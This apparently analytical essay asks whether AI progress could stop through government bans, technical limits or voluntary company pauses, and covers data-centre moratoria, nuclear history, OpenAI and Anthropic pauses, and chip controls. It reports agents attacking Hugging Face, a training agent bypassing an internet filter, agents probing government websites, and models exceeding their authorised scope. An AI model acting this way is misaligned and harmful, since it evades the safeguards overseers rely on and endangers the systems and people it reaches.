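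Texas could make a much larger difference. Its outgoing Republican governor, Greg Abbott, has frozen environmental permits and grid connections for data centres while the state carries out an audit, according to Newstream's *Trump po volebním debaklu láká na bohatství z AI*. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated him, wants to extend the freeze until Texas passes laws to protect residents. Heffernan cites an estimate that the state accounts for nearly 30% of the American data centre capacity due to open in 2028. According to International Business Times, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short moratoria could affect about 45% of planned expansion in the country.

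American moratoria would delay AI by months rather than years if they were short. Suppose the world's supply of AI computing power would normally grow 2.5-fold in a year, from 1 unit to 2.5. If moratoria prevented 45% of the additions, it would reach only about 1.8, roughly four months behind the normal trend. If they prevented 30%, it would be less than three months behind. Both estimates overstate the delay from one year of American moratoria, because they apply the American percentages to the whole world. A freeze that lasted several years would cause a much longer delay.

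#### Does building move elsewhere?

Some data centre projects blocked in one state will probably move to another. Trump has promised to work with states that want to get rich from AI, so a developer refused in one state can look for another that welcomes the investment. But suitable sites with enough power are scarce. National Law Review notes early signs that data centres with approvals and power are becoming more valuable, which suggests that replacements are hard to find.

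Companies are also changing what they build. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, around the size at which many of the new limits begin. A 6-gigawatt training run would need 240 sites of 25 megawatts, which would be difficult to link. Small sites are better suited to serving customers, so a developer could move that work to them and free its largest sites for training. Local limits may therefore slow the growth of AI services more than they slow the next frontier model.

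### What happened to earlier calls for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No six-month pause followed, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, that July.

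The 2023 letter did not lead to a halt, but conditions have changed since. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it, and its supporters could not then point to an incident like the one at Hugging Face. By September 2026 all three had asked for a slower pace. The letter's failure is therefore poor evidence about public opinion or the companies' attitudes in 2027. It is better evidence about competition between developers and between countries, which made each reluctant to stop alone in 2023 and still does.

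California's SB 1047 would have allowed training to continue but required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut those models down. It would also have let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, although his fellow Democrats controlled both houses of the legislature. A year later he signed the weaker SB 53.

If Congress follows the same pattern in 2027, demands for a pause will lead to rules on audits and incident reports rather than a pause. Lau and colleagues report, for example, that Representative Lori Trahan is already rewriting the Frontier Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and that she may proceed without her Republican co-author.

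Two failed proposals do not rule out a halt after a worse incident. Wiblin expects that only an event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack could change Trump's mind or produce a majority large enough to override him. His examples are AI disabling critical infrastructure or causing a pandemic, and he urges campaigners to draft legislation now so that it is ready. But the Hugging Face attack affected opinion without producing a federal law by the end of November, so another incident of similar size might lead to more bills but no law.

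### The comparison with nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. For decades afterward, utilities ordered no reactors that they went on to complete. But the industry's growth had already begun to fail before the accident, so the accident may not be what ended it. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and the accident. Congress never banned new reactors, and plants already under construction continued to open into the 1990s.

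Scholars disagree about how much regulation was to blame. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that regulators kept tightening the rules while plants were under construction, so builders had to change designs and redo finished work. He estimated that this quadrupled the cost of a plant after adjusting for inflation.

Other researchers give more weight to different causes. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs nearly tripled among American plants begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Rules introduced after 1979 cannot explain that increase, though earlier ones may have contributed. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) traced more than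 half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to factors outside the reactor hardware, such as the supervision of labour. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made plants that took many years to build a poor investment.

Rising costs seem to have directly caused the decline, and regulation was one of several reasons they rose. The American case was therefore mainly a loss of investment, not a government halt. AI development could slow in a similar way, without any legislature voting to stop training, if permit delays, audits and liability made each new model more expensive.

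The nuclear case also shows that a conditional pause can last for decades. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The condition was still unmet nearly half a century later. Hinojosa's proposed pause in Texas and the one in the Sanders–Casar bill would also depend on future rules, so either could last much longer than its supporters expect.

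But AI is harder to stop than nuclear power was. A utility that gave up on a reactor could burn coal or gas instead, whereas a developer that stops training has no other way to produce a much stronger model. A town that refuses a data centre can still use a model trained a thousand miles away. Better algorithms can also improve AI on existing chips, while reactors took years to build. And demand for AI computing power exceeds supply, so developers have more reason to accept extra costs than utilities had in the 1970s.

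Rivalry between countries also makes AI different from nuclear power. Germany passed a law to close all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan and shut the last of them in 2023, so an accident, even one abroad, can lead to a ban. But Trump and many members of Congress fear that a country that kept developing AI would gain a decisive military or economic advantage, a fear German politicians did not have about reactors. An accident that made AI look more dangerous could also make it look more powerful.

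## What do the AI companies' own pauses show?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their most advanced work in the second half of 2026, although no law required it. Such a pause is neither a technical wall nor a government halt, because the company could resume and improve its models whenever it liked.

From outside, a company's pause can look like either a technical wall or a government halt, because the public sees only that no better model appears. A company that blames safety may have run out of ways to improve its models, or may be obeying a private order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused" and could only list possible reasons. It also mentioned a White House plan to vet models before wide release, which gives companies a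 motive to hold models back before any rule exists.

### What each company stopped

OpenAI's first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Siegler notes that the company called this "pacing" and wanted time to work on misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. GPT-6 Astra still reached its first customers on 3 September.

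On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, but work on less capable models could continue. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also attributes the pause to the filter bypass, whereas the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI has not said when the pause ended, but it has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it must have resumed at least some of the work.

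News about a model between those two came a few days later. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but shelved it because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The model already existed, so this was a decision about release.

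Anthropic's first pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, the company described halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises. Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers these incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe. The company kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

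Anthropic's second pause delays pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. If he is not satisfied by January, the delay will continue.

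Anthropic has moved dozens of people from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to security, alignment and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The company is also holding back the general release of some frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for part of the delay.

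He also announced a new rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable, though safety work may go ahead. The rule is meant to stop AI from speeding up its own development faster than people can study the results. If a new model made research 10% faster than its predecessor did (an invented figure), Anthropic would lose about a day and a half of progress by waiting two weeks to use it, and six to nine days under the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require. If the new model doubled the pace of research, the same waits would delay progress by 14 days and 60 to 90 days. The rule therefore does little today and would matter much more if AI came to do most of the research.

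### The case for "pacing"

The two companies explain their pauses in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large part of the internet's computers.

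Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study those behaviours directly. He believes that one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk. But he writes that pacing does not mean halting training. In November he went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely.

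OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on AI's intelligence and a condition for raising them. To pass the first limit, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor what its models do. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman predicted that monitoring and alignment would be the "limiters on progress" in the near term.

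If Altman is right, AI development could slow down because of an unsolved technical problem without hitting a technical wall. Developers would still know how to train a more capable model but would choose not to because they could not control it. A less careful competitor could train it anyway.

### Are the companies sincere?

Amodei and Altman say their caution is real. Before the September pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common. A year earlier, a journalist had also judged Anthropic's caution to be real, writing in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it".

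Each of OpenAI's pauses followed a specific security failure, the September one within days, which supports this reading. OpenAI says pausing put it at a real competitive disadvantage but gives no figure.

Six weeks is also a meaningful delay for Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate of about 15 points a year. A six-week delay is therefore nearly as long as the gap between first and second place. Anthropic will make up some of that time through its smaller experiments.

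The idea of limiting progress is also older than the companies' plans to sell shares, so OpenAI did not invent it to suit the stock market in 2026. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) suggested that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of capability at the frontier. However, OpenAI trained ever stronger models for the next three years without such a cap.

#### Margins and share prices

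Other observers see the pauses as a business decision. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, points out that training costs billions of dollars while most business customers do not use the newest models. She says selling existing models is more profitable, which helps a company that is about to face public investors. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, likewise expects developers to advance only as fast as the market can absorb. The title of Albergotti's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) puts him closer to this view than he was a year before, though a company's fear can be sincere even when pausing is also good business.

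PYMNTS also cites data that weakens the argument about customers. In that data, the top 1% of businesses provide the vast majority of AI developers' revenue from companies, and those heavy users may want the best model. A better commercial explanation is the shortage of chips. Anthropic has had more customers than its servers could handle, so chips that it does not use for pretraining in November and December could earn money immediately by serving them. Nobody has shown that it used the chips this way.

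The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed case against Anthropic. The company's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days later. But Anthropic had already listed the delay among the risks to investors on 26 October, in the document it filed before selling shares. The post concludes that Anthropic presented the delay as a danger before the listing and as leadership afterwards.

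That filing is better evidence for the delay than against it. A false statement to investors can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. A company that wanted to impress investors would also have little reason to list the delay as a risk.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this does not settle the matter, because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced many funds to buy. Tech Trenches also lists warnings from Anthropic that were close in time to a product launch or a step towards the listing. But Anthropic released new models every month or two and listed in the same year, so almost any date would have been close to one of these events.

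#### Rules that burden rivals

Another commercial motive is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules of their industry to suit themselves. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of it in October 2025. Mikhailov expects a slowdown to lead to rules that would hurt cheaper Chinese models and models with published weights. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that rules suited to companies that can afford many lawyers let the leaders shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

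The law Amodei proposes would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most small companies would be exempt. The burden would fall on newcomers trying to catch up, which would have to pay for the same tests and wait the same number of days with far less money. Anthropic also damaged its own case in October, when a bill it had been promoting in Congress leaked. Tech Trenches reports that the draft would have overridden some state AI rules, including, according to critics, parts of a California law Anthropic had endorsed.

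Anthropic then promised to revise the draft, and in his November essay Amodei asks Congress to let states go further than federal law and to leave companies liable for harm. Together, these changes would expose Anthropic to more regulation and more lawsuits. In UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok replies more generally that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas AI companies are arguing in public to an audience that distrusts them. The leaked bill is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic had promoted it privately.

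#### Could a pause hide a stall?

None of these critics says that the companies have stopped making progress and are using safety as an excuse. Siegler comes closest when he wonders whether they are "simply out of compute capacity", but that would be a shortage of computing power, not a failure of the methods. The possibility that safety is an excuse for stalled progress is still worth testing. If a company's latest training run disappointed, it would have good reason to call the delay a safety measure, since the truth could scare off investors.

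Some facts fit the claim of a technical wall. Anthropic postponed a pretraining run and moved staff away from pretraining, the stage whose returns sceptics doubt most. Outsiders cannot check the run's original start date or the reason for the delay, because both come only from the company. METR's examination of the company ended on 29 October, before the run was originally due to start.

The evidence against a stall is stronger. METR, drawing partly on unreleased models, found that Anthropic's progress had sped up and foresaw no significant bottleneck in the coming year. Readers have to take much of this on trust, however. The legal argument also applies here. If pretraining had stopped working, a company that told investors it was delaying a run to prevent theft would be misleading them about its main business.

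OpenAI has made such a deception harder by deciding to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time. If pretraining stalls, perplexity should stop falling. Pachocki admits that developers calculate perplexity differently, but that matters less when comparing one company's models. OpenAI could still choose which results to publish.

New releases are weak evidence about whether a larger pretraining run would succeed. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but it may have pretrained the underlying networks long before. The releases do show that its later stages of training still work, but the model due to begin training in January will be a better test of larger-scale pretraining.

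OpenAI's pauses look mostly like caution. Anthropic's delay probably combines caution with commercial advantage, but nothing published so far shows how much of each. A hidden stall is possible but has the least support.

### Why a pause is hard to keep up

A company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up or move ahead. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that pauses for several months could therefore lose its lead and eventually the revenue that pays for its safety research. A stock market listing adds to the pressure not to pause, because shareholders may object to a delay they consider too costly.

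Companies also can't see whether others are showing the same restraint. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing its rivals' standards. Amodei's remedy is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI has promised to do so too. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic and OpenAI have only partly kept this promise, in part because they want to protect trade secrets. Without such access, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic follows its 14-day rule, or where it draws the line between safety research and work on capability.

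An agreement between the companies would help, but Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The likely obstacle is competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says he wants companies to set voluntary standards while they wait for legislation, because laws take time and AI is moving quickly. In his second essay, he adds that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

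### How pauses distort public measures

Public measures of AI progress mostly cover released models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If they did, a chart of released models would show progress slowing even though research had not slowed.

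Suppose a developer's best model improves by a steady 15 points a year on the Epoch index, but the company releases nothing for six months. Its public scores stay flat, then jump by 7.5 points at the next release. Commentators might conclude in the fifth month that progress has hit a wall and in the seventh that it has sped up dramatically, although the pace inside the company never changed. According to Amodei, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, so part of the jump observers saw at its release may have come from the delay.

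A delay in training, by contrast, really does slow progress, but outsiders notice only later because the company still has finished models to release. If a model normally comes out six months after pretraining begins, Anthropic's delay would move a release from about May 2027 to July. Observers who have forgotten the announcement by then may take the gap as a sign that the methods are failing. To avoid this mistake, analysts would need to know when a company began and finished training each model, but developers rarely publish those dates.

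## What would each claim lead us to observe?

Most of what the public sees, such as a year without better models, fits both claims equally well. The best evidence for a government halt would be that developers outside its reach train models beyond the level where restricted developers stopped. The best evidence for a technical wall would be that developers who are free to train keep adding inputs but get less improvement than their own scaling laws predicted.

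A ban on training would normally be public, but it would be harder to tell whether the ban had held progress back, because the methods might have failed at the same level anyway. The table shows what to expect if only one cause is at work. It splits the wall claim into failing returns and a resource ceiling because the two have different signs.

| Observable | Failing returns | Resource ceiling | Government halt | Does it separate a wall from a halt? |
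|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public models over a year | Hardly improve | Improve slowly or hardly at all | Hardly improve | No |
| Size of the largest training runs | Keeps growing at first | Levels off as inputs run short | Stops at the legal limit | Partly |
| Runs just below a legal threshold | No cluster | No cluster | A cluster | Yes, if larger runs are banned |
| Small experiments | Worse than the predicted loss curve | On the curve | On the curve | Only failing returns from a halt |
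| Gap between internal and released models | Small | Small | Grows under a release ban, shrinks under a training ban | No |
| Chip prices and orders | Fall after disappointing results | High prices and waiting lists if chips are scarce | Orders fall around the date of the law | Partly |
| Followers' distance from the leader | Shrinks | Usually shrinks | Shrinks if the law spares the followers | No |
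| Progress in unrestricted countries | Stops at about the same level | Depends on local supplies | Continues past the old frontier | Yes, if such countries have enough chips |
| Order of events | Capability stalls, then investment falls | Capability slows while spending stays high | The law comes first, or the fear of it | Partly |

### Training runs and experiments

If publicly available models show no improvement for a year, we can't tell which of the three causes is responsible, because each would keep better models from the public. Progress would also appear to stop if a company chose to pause, or if models already scored near the maximum on the benchmark.

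The size of training runs helps distinguish the cases mainly at the beginning. If returns are failing, a developer finds out by training a larger model and seeing disappointing results, so the largest runs should keep growing for a while after capability levels off. Under a resource ceiling or a ban, training runs stop growing before capability levels off. Later the three cases look alike, since a company that gets nothing from larger runs will eventually stop paying for them.

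In Whitfill and colleagues' model, capability growth slows in proportion to compute growth, so we can use it to distinguish a shortage of compute from falling returns. If a developer's compute grows half as fast as before and its models' time horizon takes twice as long to double, the developer has only run short of compute. If the doubling time lengthens while compute grows as fast as before, each increase in compute is adding less capability. The comparison needs at least several months of data, because algorithmic progress takes time to adjust and new models take time to train.

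Only a rule would make training runs cluster just below a compute threshold. Companies run out of chips and electricity at different levels, whereas a law gives all of them a reason to stop at the same number. If a regulator's records showed many runs just under 10²⁵ FLOP and almost none just above, the law would be the obvious explanation.

American chip controls have already produced this pattern in products. The 2022 rules restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections. A year later, the Commerce Department replaced connection speed as a criterion with performance density, a chip's performance relative to its area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also made exporters report sales of some chips just below the new threshold, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's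 *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes.

Runs below a threshold may also be more capable than their size suggests. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on a debate about pausing AI, quotes Nora Belrose warning that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, for example by using fewer parameters more efficiently. A reader commenting on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the weight of warships. American designers got more performance out of the permitted weight, and Italy misreported its ships' weights.

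A cluster of training runs just below a legal threshold shows that the law affects what developers do, but not that it stops progress. A threshold that only triggers safety tests would also cause this clustering. Even if the law bans larger runs, the cluster doesn't show whether those runs would have produced better models.

A developer can test whether returns are failing by training a series of small models, fitting a scaling law to the smallest, and checking whether the others reach the predicted loss. If returns are failing, the larger models in the series may come out worse than predicted. A ban or a chip shortage would not cause that result, because neither changes the relationship between compute and loss. A ban on runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would leave runs of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP legal, so a restricted company could keep checking.

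This test can miss a wall that appears only in models larger than anyone is allowed to train. It also covers only pretraining, because developers have no equally reliable formula for reinforcement learning. A treaty that restricted research as well as training might outlaw the experiments used in the test.

If a government bans only the release of new models, the gap between companies' internal and public models grows, because companies can keep training models they cannot sell. A ban on training closes the gap, because companies can still release the models they have finished. A technical wall also closes it, because the newest internal model is hardly better than the public one. A small gap therefore fits either claim. A large gap rules out a wall at the level of the public models, but it doesn't show that a government blocked release, because a company may have chosen to hold a model back.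 Outsiders can also rarely measure the gap.

### Chips and money

If chips are the scarce input, buyers bid up their price and wait for delivery. If additional training stops yielding returns, companies have less reason to order chips for training, though they still need them to serve customers. A ban also cuts orders for training, but the drop should coincide with the law or with the first signs that it will pass. If the ban is regional, the drop in orders should be too.

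An electricity shortage complicates this comparison, because chips without power sit idle just as banned ones do. Analysts would have to check whether data centres in the affected region could get more power.

The November 2026 rule on renting out chips to Chinese companies is a small example of a legal cause. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Bloomberg report that the rule left Asian data centres with spare capacity. Elsewhere, demand for AI computing power still exceeded supply. Failing returns would have reduced demand in other regions too, and in a worldwide chip shortage other customers would have quickly taken the spare capacity.

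The order in which investment and capability fall is a less reliable sign. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, describes how funders might cut their spending if AI does not become profitable soon enough. Investment would then fall before progress slows, even though the methods still work. With failing returns, investors leave after models disappoint. With a resource ceiling, spending can stay high as progress slows, because each chip or megawatt costs more.

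However, investors act on expectations. They may withdraw months before a ban takes effect, or before the public learns that a training run has failed, and either withdrawal would look like an ordinary loss of confidence. The order of events is stronger evidence when internal documents show what investors knew and when.

### Followers and unrestricted rivals

Followers catch up with a leader that has stopped, whatever the cause, unless the same ban or shortage stops them too. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that knowledge spreads fast enough to close 10.6% of the gap between leader and follower each month. That spread alone would halve the gap to a stationary leader in about six months. A shrinking gap is therefore weak evidence about why the leader stopped.

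If a country without a ban starts behind the restricted country and then surpasses its best models, better models were still possible. That is strong evidence that the law was holding the restricted country back. If several rivals with different chips, data and methods all stop at about the same level, a technical wall becomes much more likely.

An observer could mistake the effects of a leader's pause for a technical wall in two ways. First, in the model's baseline, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to overtake a leader that pauses alone, so a first year without overtaking is weak evidence for a wall. Second, followers that learn by imitating the leader may also stall near its level, because they have nothing more advanced to copy. Their stall would look like a wall even though the leader's halt caused it.

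If a ban covered every capable country, forecasters could not compare capable countries with and without a ban. They would have to rely on small experiments and on what happened when the ban ended.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much each observation should change a forecaster's mind. In its simplest form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one claim is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. An observation that is equally probable under both claims has a ratio of 1 and doesn't help us tell them apart.

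Suppose a country has banned larger training runs, progress there has stopped, and a forecaster thinks a technical wall and the ban are equally likely to be the cause. All the probabilities here are invented.

| Observation | Probability if a wall | Probability if a halt | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a halt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| A flat year | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 50% |
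| Small experiments stay on the curve | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 | 75% |
| Unrestricted rivals overtake | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | About 94% |

The odds of a government halt against a technical wall start at 1 to 1, and the flat year doesn't change them. The evidence from the experiments raises them to 3 to 1 in favour of the halt, and the evidence from the rivals raises them to 15 to 1, a probability of 15 in 16.

The probability of 0.3 allows for a resource ceiling and for a wall that does not show up in small models. The probability that the rivals overtake under a halt is only 0.5 because they may lack the chips or need longer than the forecaster has waited. Their failure to overtake would have been much weaker evidence than their success. The ratio would have been 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of a halt would have fallen from 75% to about 63%.

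Multiplying the ratios assumes that the observations are independent once we know which claim is true. For example, if there is a wall, the experimental results must not change the chance that rivals overtake. This assumption can easily fail because "a wall" covers two causes.

Suppose the forecaster thinks that a wall, if there is one, has a 0.75 probability of being failing returns and a 0.25 probability of being a resource ceiling. The probability that experiments stay on the curve is 0.1 under failing returns and 0.9 under a ceiling, so the weighted average is the 0.3 in the table. The probability that rivals overtake is zero under failing returns and 0.4 under a ceiling, since another country may have more electricity. The weighted average is 0.1.

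Once the experiments have stayed on the curve, there is a three-quarters chance that any wall would be a resource ceiling. If there is a wall, the chance that rivals overtake is then 0.3 instead of 0.1. This lowers the last likelihood ratio from 5 to about 1.7 and the final probability of a halt from 94% to 83%. A halt is still the more likely explanation, but the remaining doubt is almost three times as large.

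The example also leaves out voluntary pauses and a loss of investment. In either case, experiments could still stay on the curve and rivals could still overtake, so these observations are evidence against a technical wall but don't prove that the law was responsible.

### What should happen when a restriction ends?

If a ban was holding progress back, capability should rise faster after the ban is lifted than it did before the ban. Developers could draw on the compute overhang that built up in the meantime, using newer chips and better methods in much larger training runs. If the methods had already hit a wall, those larger runs would improve capability only slightly.

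*Pause For Thought* explains why many opponents of a pause expect a jump in progress when it ends. A pause might slow algorithms slightly because researchers could test fewer large models, but chips would keep improving. Several months of gradual progress would then come all at once. The essay also notes that companies may need more than six months to prepare their next large model. In that case, a six-month ban might have no visible effect, whether or not there was a technical wall.

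#### How large would the jump be?

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* reduces much of the dispute to two simple models. In one, developers return after a pause to the path they would have followed without it. In the other, they resume at the old rate with no jump, so a two-year pause leaves them permanently two years behind. *Cruxes for overhang* places the truth somewhere between the two but doesn't claim to know where.

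The size of the jump depends on what continues during the ban. Using Genewein and colleagues' yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 3 for better algorithms and 2.5 for higher spending, a two-year ban would have these effects:

| What continues during the ban | Effective compute available for the first run afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | As before |
| Cheaper hardware | 2.25 times as much |
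| Cheaper hardware and better algorithms | 20 times |
| Cheaper hardware, better algorithms and growing spending | About 127 times |

A ban on only the largest training runs would probably lead to a result near the bottom of the table, since companies could switch chips from serving customers to training when the ban ended. A ban that also restricted research and chip production would lead to a result nearer the top.

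Some estimates of the jump are too high. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* imagines a three-year pause during which Nvidia releases three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much compute. At Genewein and colleagues' rate of 1.5 times a year, it would buy only about 3.4 times as much.

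The post argues that people should be slow to assume that a rebound outweighs the pause that caused it, since the pause is the direct effect and the rebound only a consequence of it. This is a reasonable starting point for judging how far AI will have advanced by a given date, because the first two years of delay are certain but the catch-up is not. But the post is mainly about whether a pause makes AI safer, which also depends on how fast progress is after the pause ends.

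*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that partly catches up after a pause. The company resumes with more compute than it had when it stopped, so it passes later milestones faster. The next milestone is still late by the full length of the pause, but the last is late by less. Suppose a company pauses for a year, then passes four further milestones at double speed. If those milestones would normally be three months apart, the company has made up six months of the delay by the fourth.

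An observer should therefore look for a steeper trend over a year or more, not a sudden improvement on the day the ban ends. The first large run would take months, and engineers might struggle with a run many times larger than any they had managed.

Past technologies are little help in estimating the size of the jump. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* concludes that there are none. A reader's comment on AI Impacts' blog objects that AI may be different, because progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which a pause stops, whereas AI progress may depend on compute, which keeps getting cheaper. *Cruxes for overhang* doubts that a close historical parallel exists, since the parallel would need an equivalent of training compute that grew steadily until an outside event interrupted its growth.

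#### Could a wall also end in a jump?

A jump can also follow a technical plateau, so it does not always mean that a law was responsible. Leicht points out that computing power can keep getting cheaper during a plateau. A better method found later can then immediately use far more compute than earlier methods used, and progress may be explosive. He asks readers to imagine that language models had arrived when compute was 100 times as cost-efficient.

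If AI progress suddenly speeds up, when it happens and which companies speed up first can help show whether the cause was the end of a ban or a new technical method. The end of a ban should speed up progress at many of the companies it covered, using methods they already knew. A new method should first help whoever found it, and its timing should be unrelated to changes in the law.

If no jump follows the end of the ban, that is weaker evidence, because staff may have left during the ban, investors may fear another one, and companies may have moved their chips to other work. A wall becomes the better explanation only if developers train much larger models and those models disappoint.

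### American chip controls on China

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. This is the best real case of a state trying to hold back AI development, although the restrictions target another country and cover chips rather than training. Because the leading American companies remained free to train models, the case shows what happens to restricted followers but not what would happen if the frontier itself stopped.

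#### How much compute did the controls remove?

The controls left large gaps. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them in data centres abroad. A 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention rented computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Commerce Department now says the rule always covered such rentals.

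Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. If both figures are right, more than 40% of that computing power reached Chinese companies despite the controls.

The policy also changed several times. In July 2025 the White House again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China, reversing a recent ban. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that sales of the stronger H200 would be refused and introduced case-by-case review. It also limits shipments to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States. China then effectively blocked H200 imports to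 push its companies towards domestic chips, so some of the shortage is due to Chinese policy.

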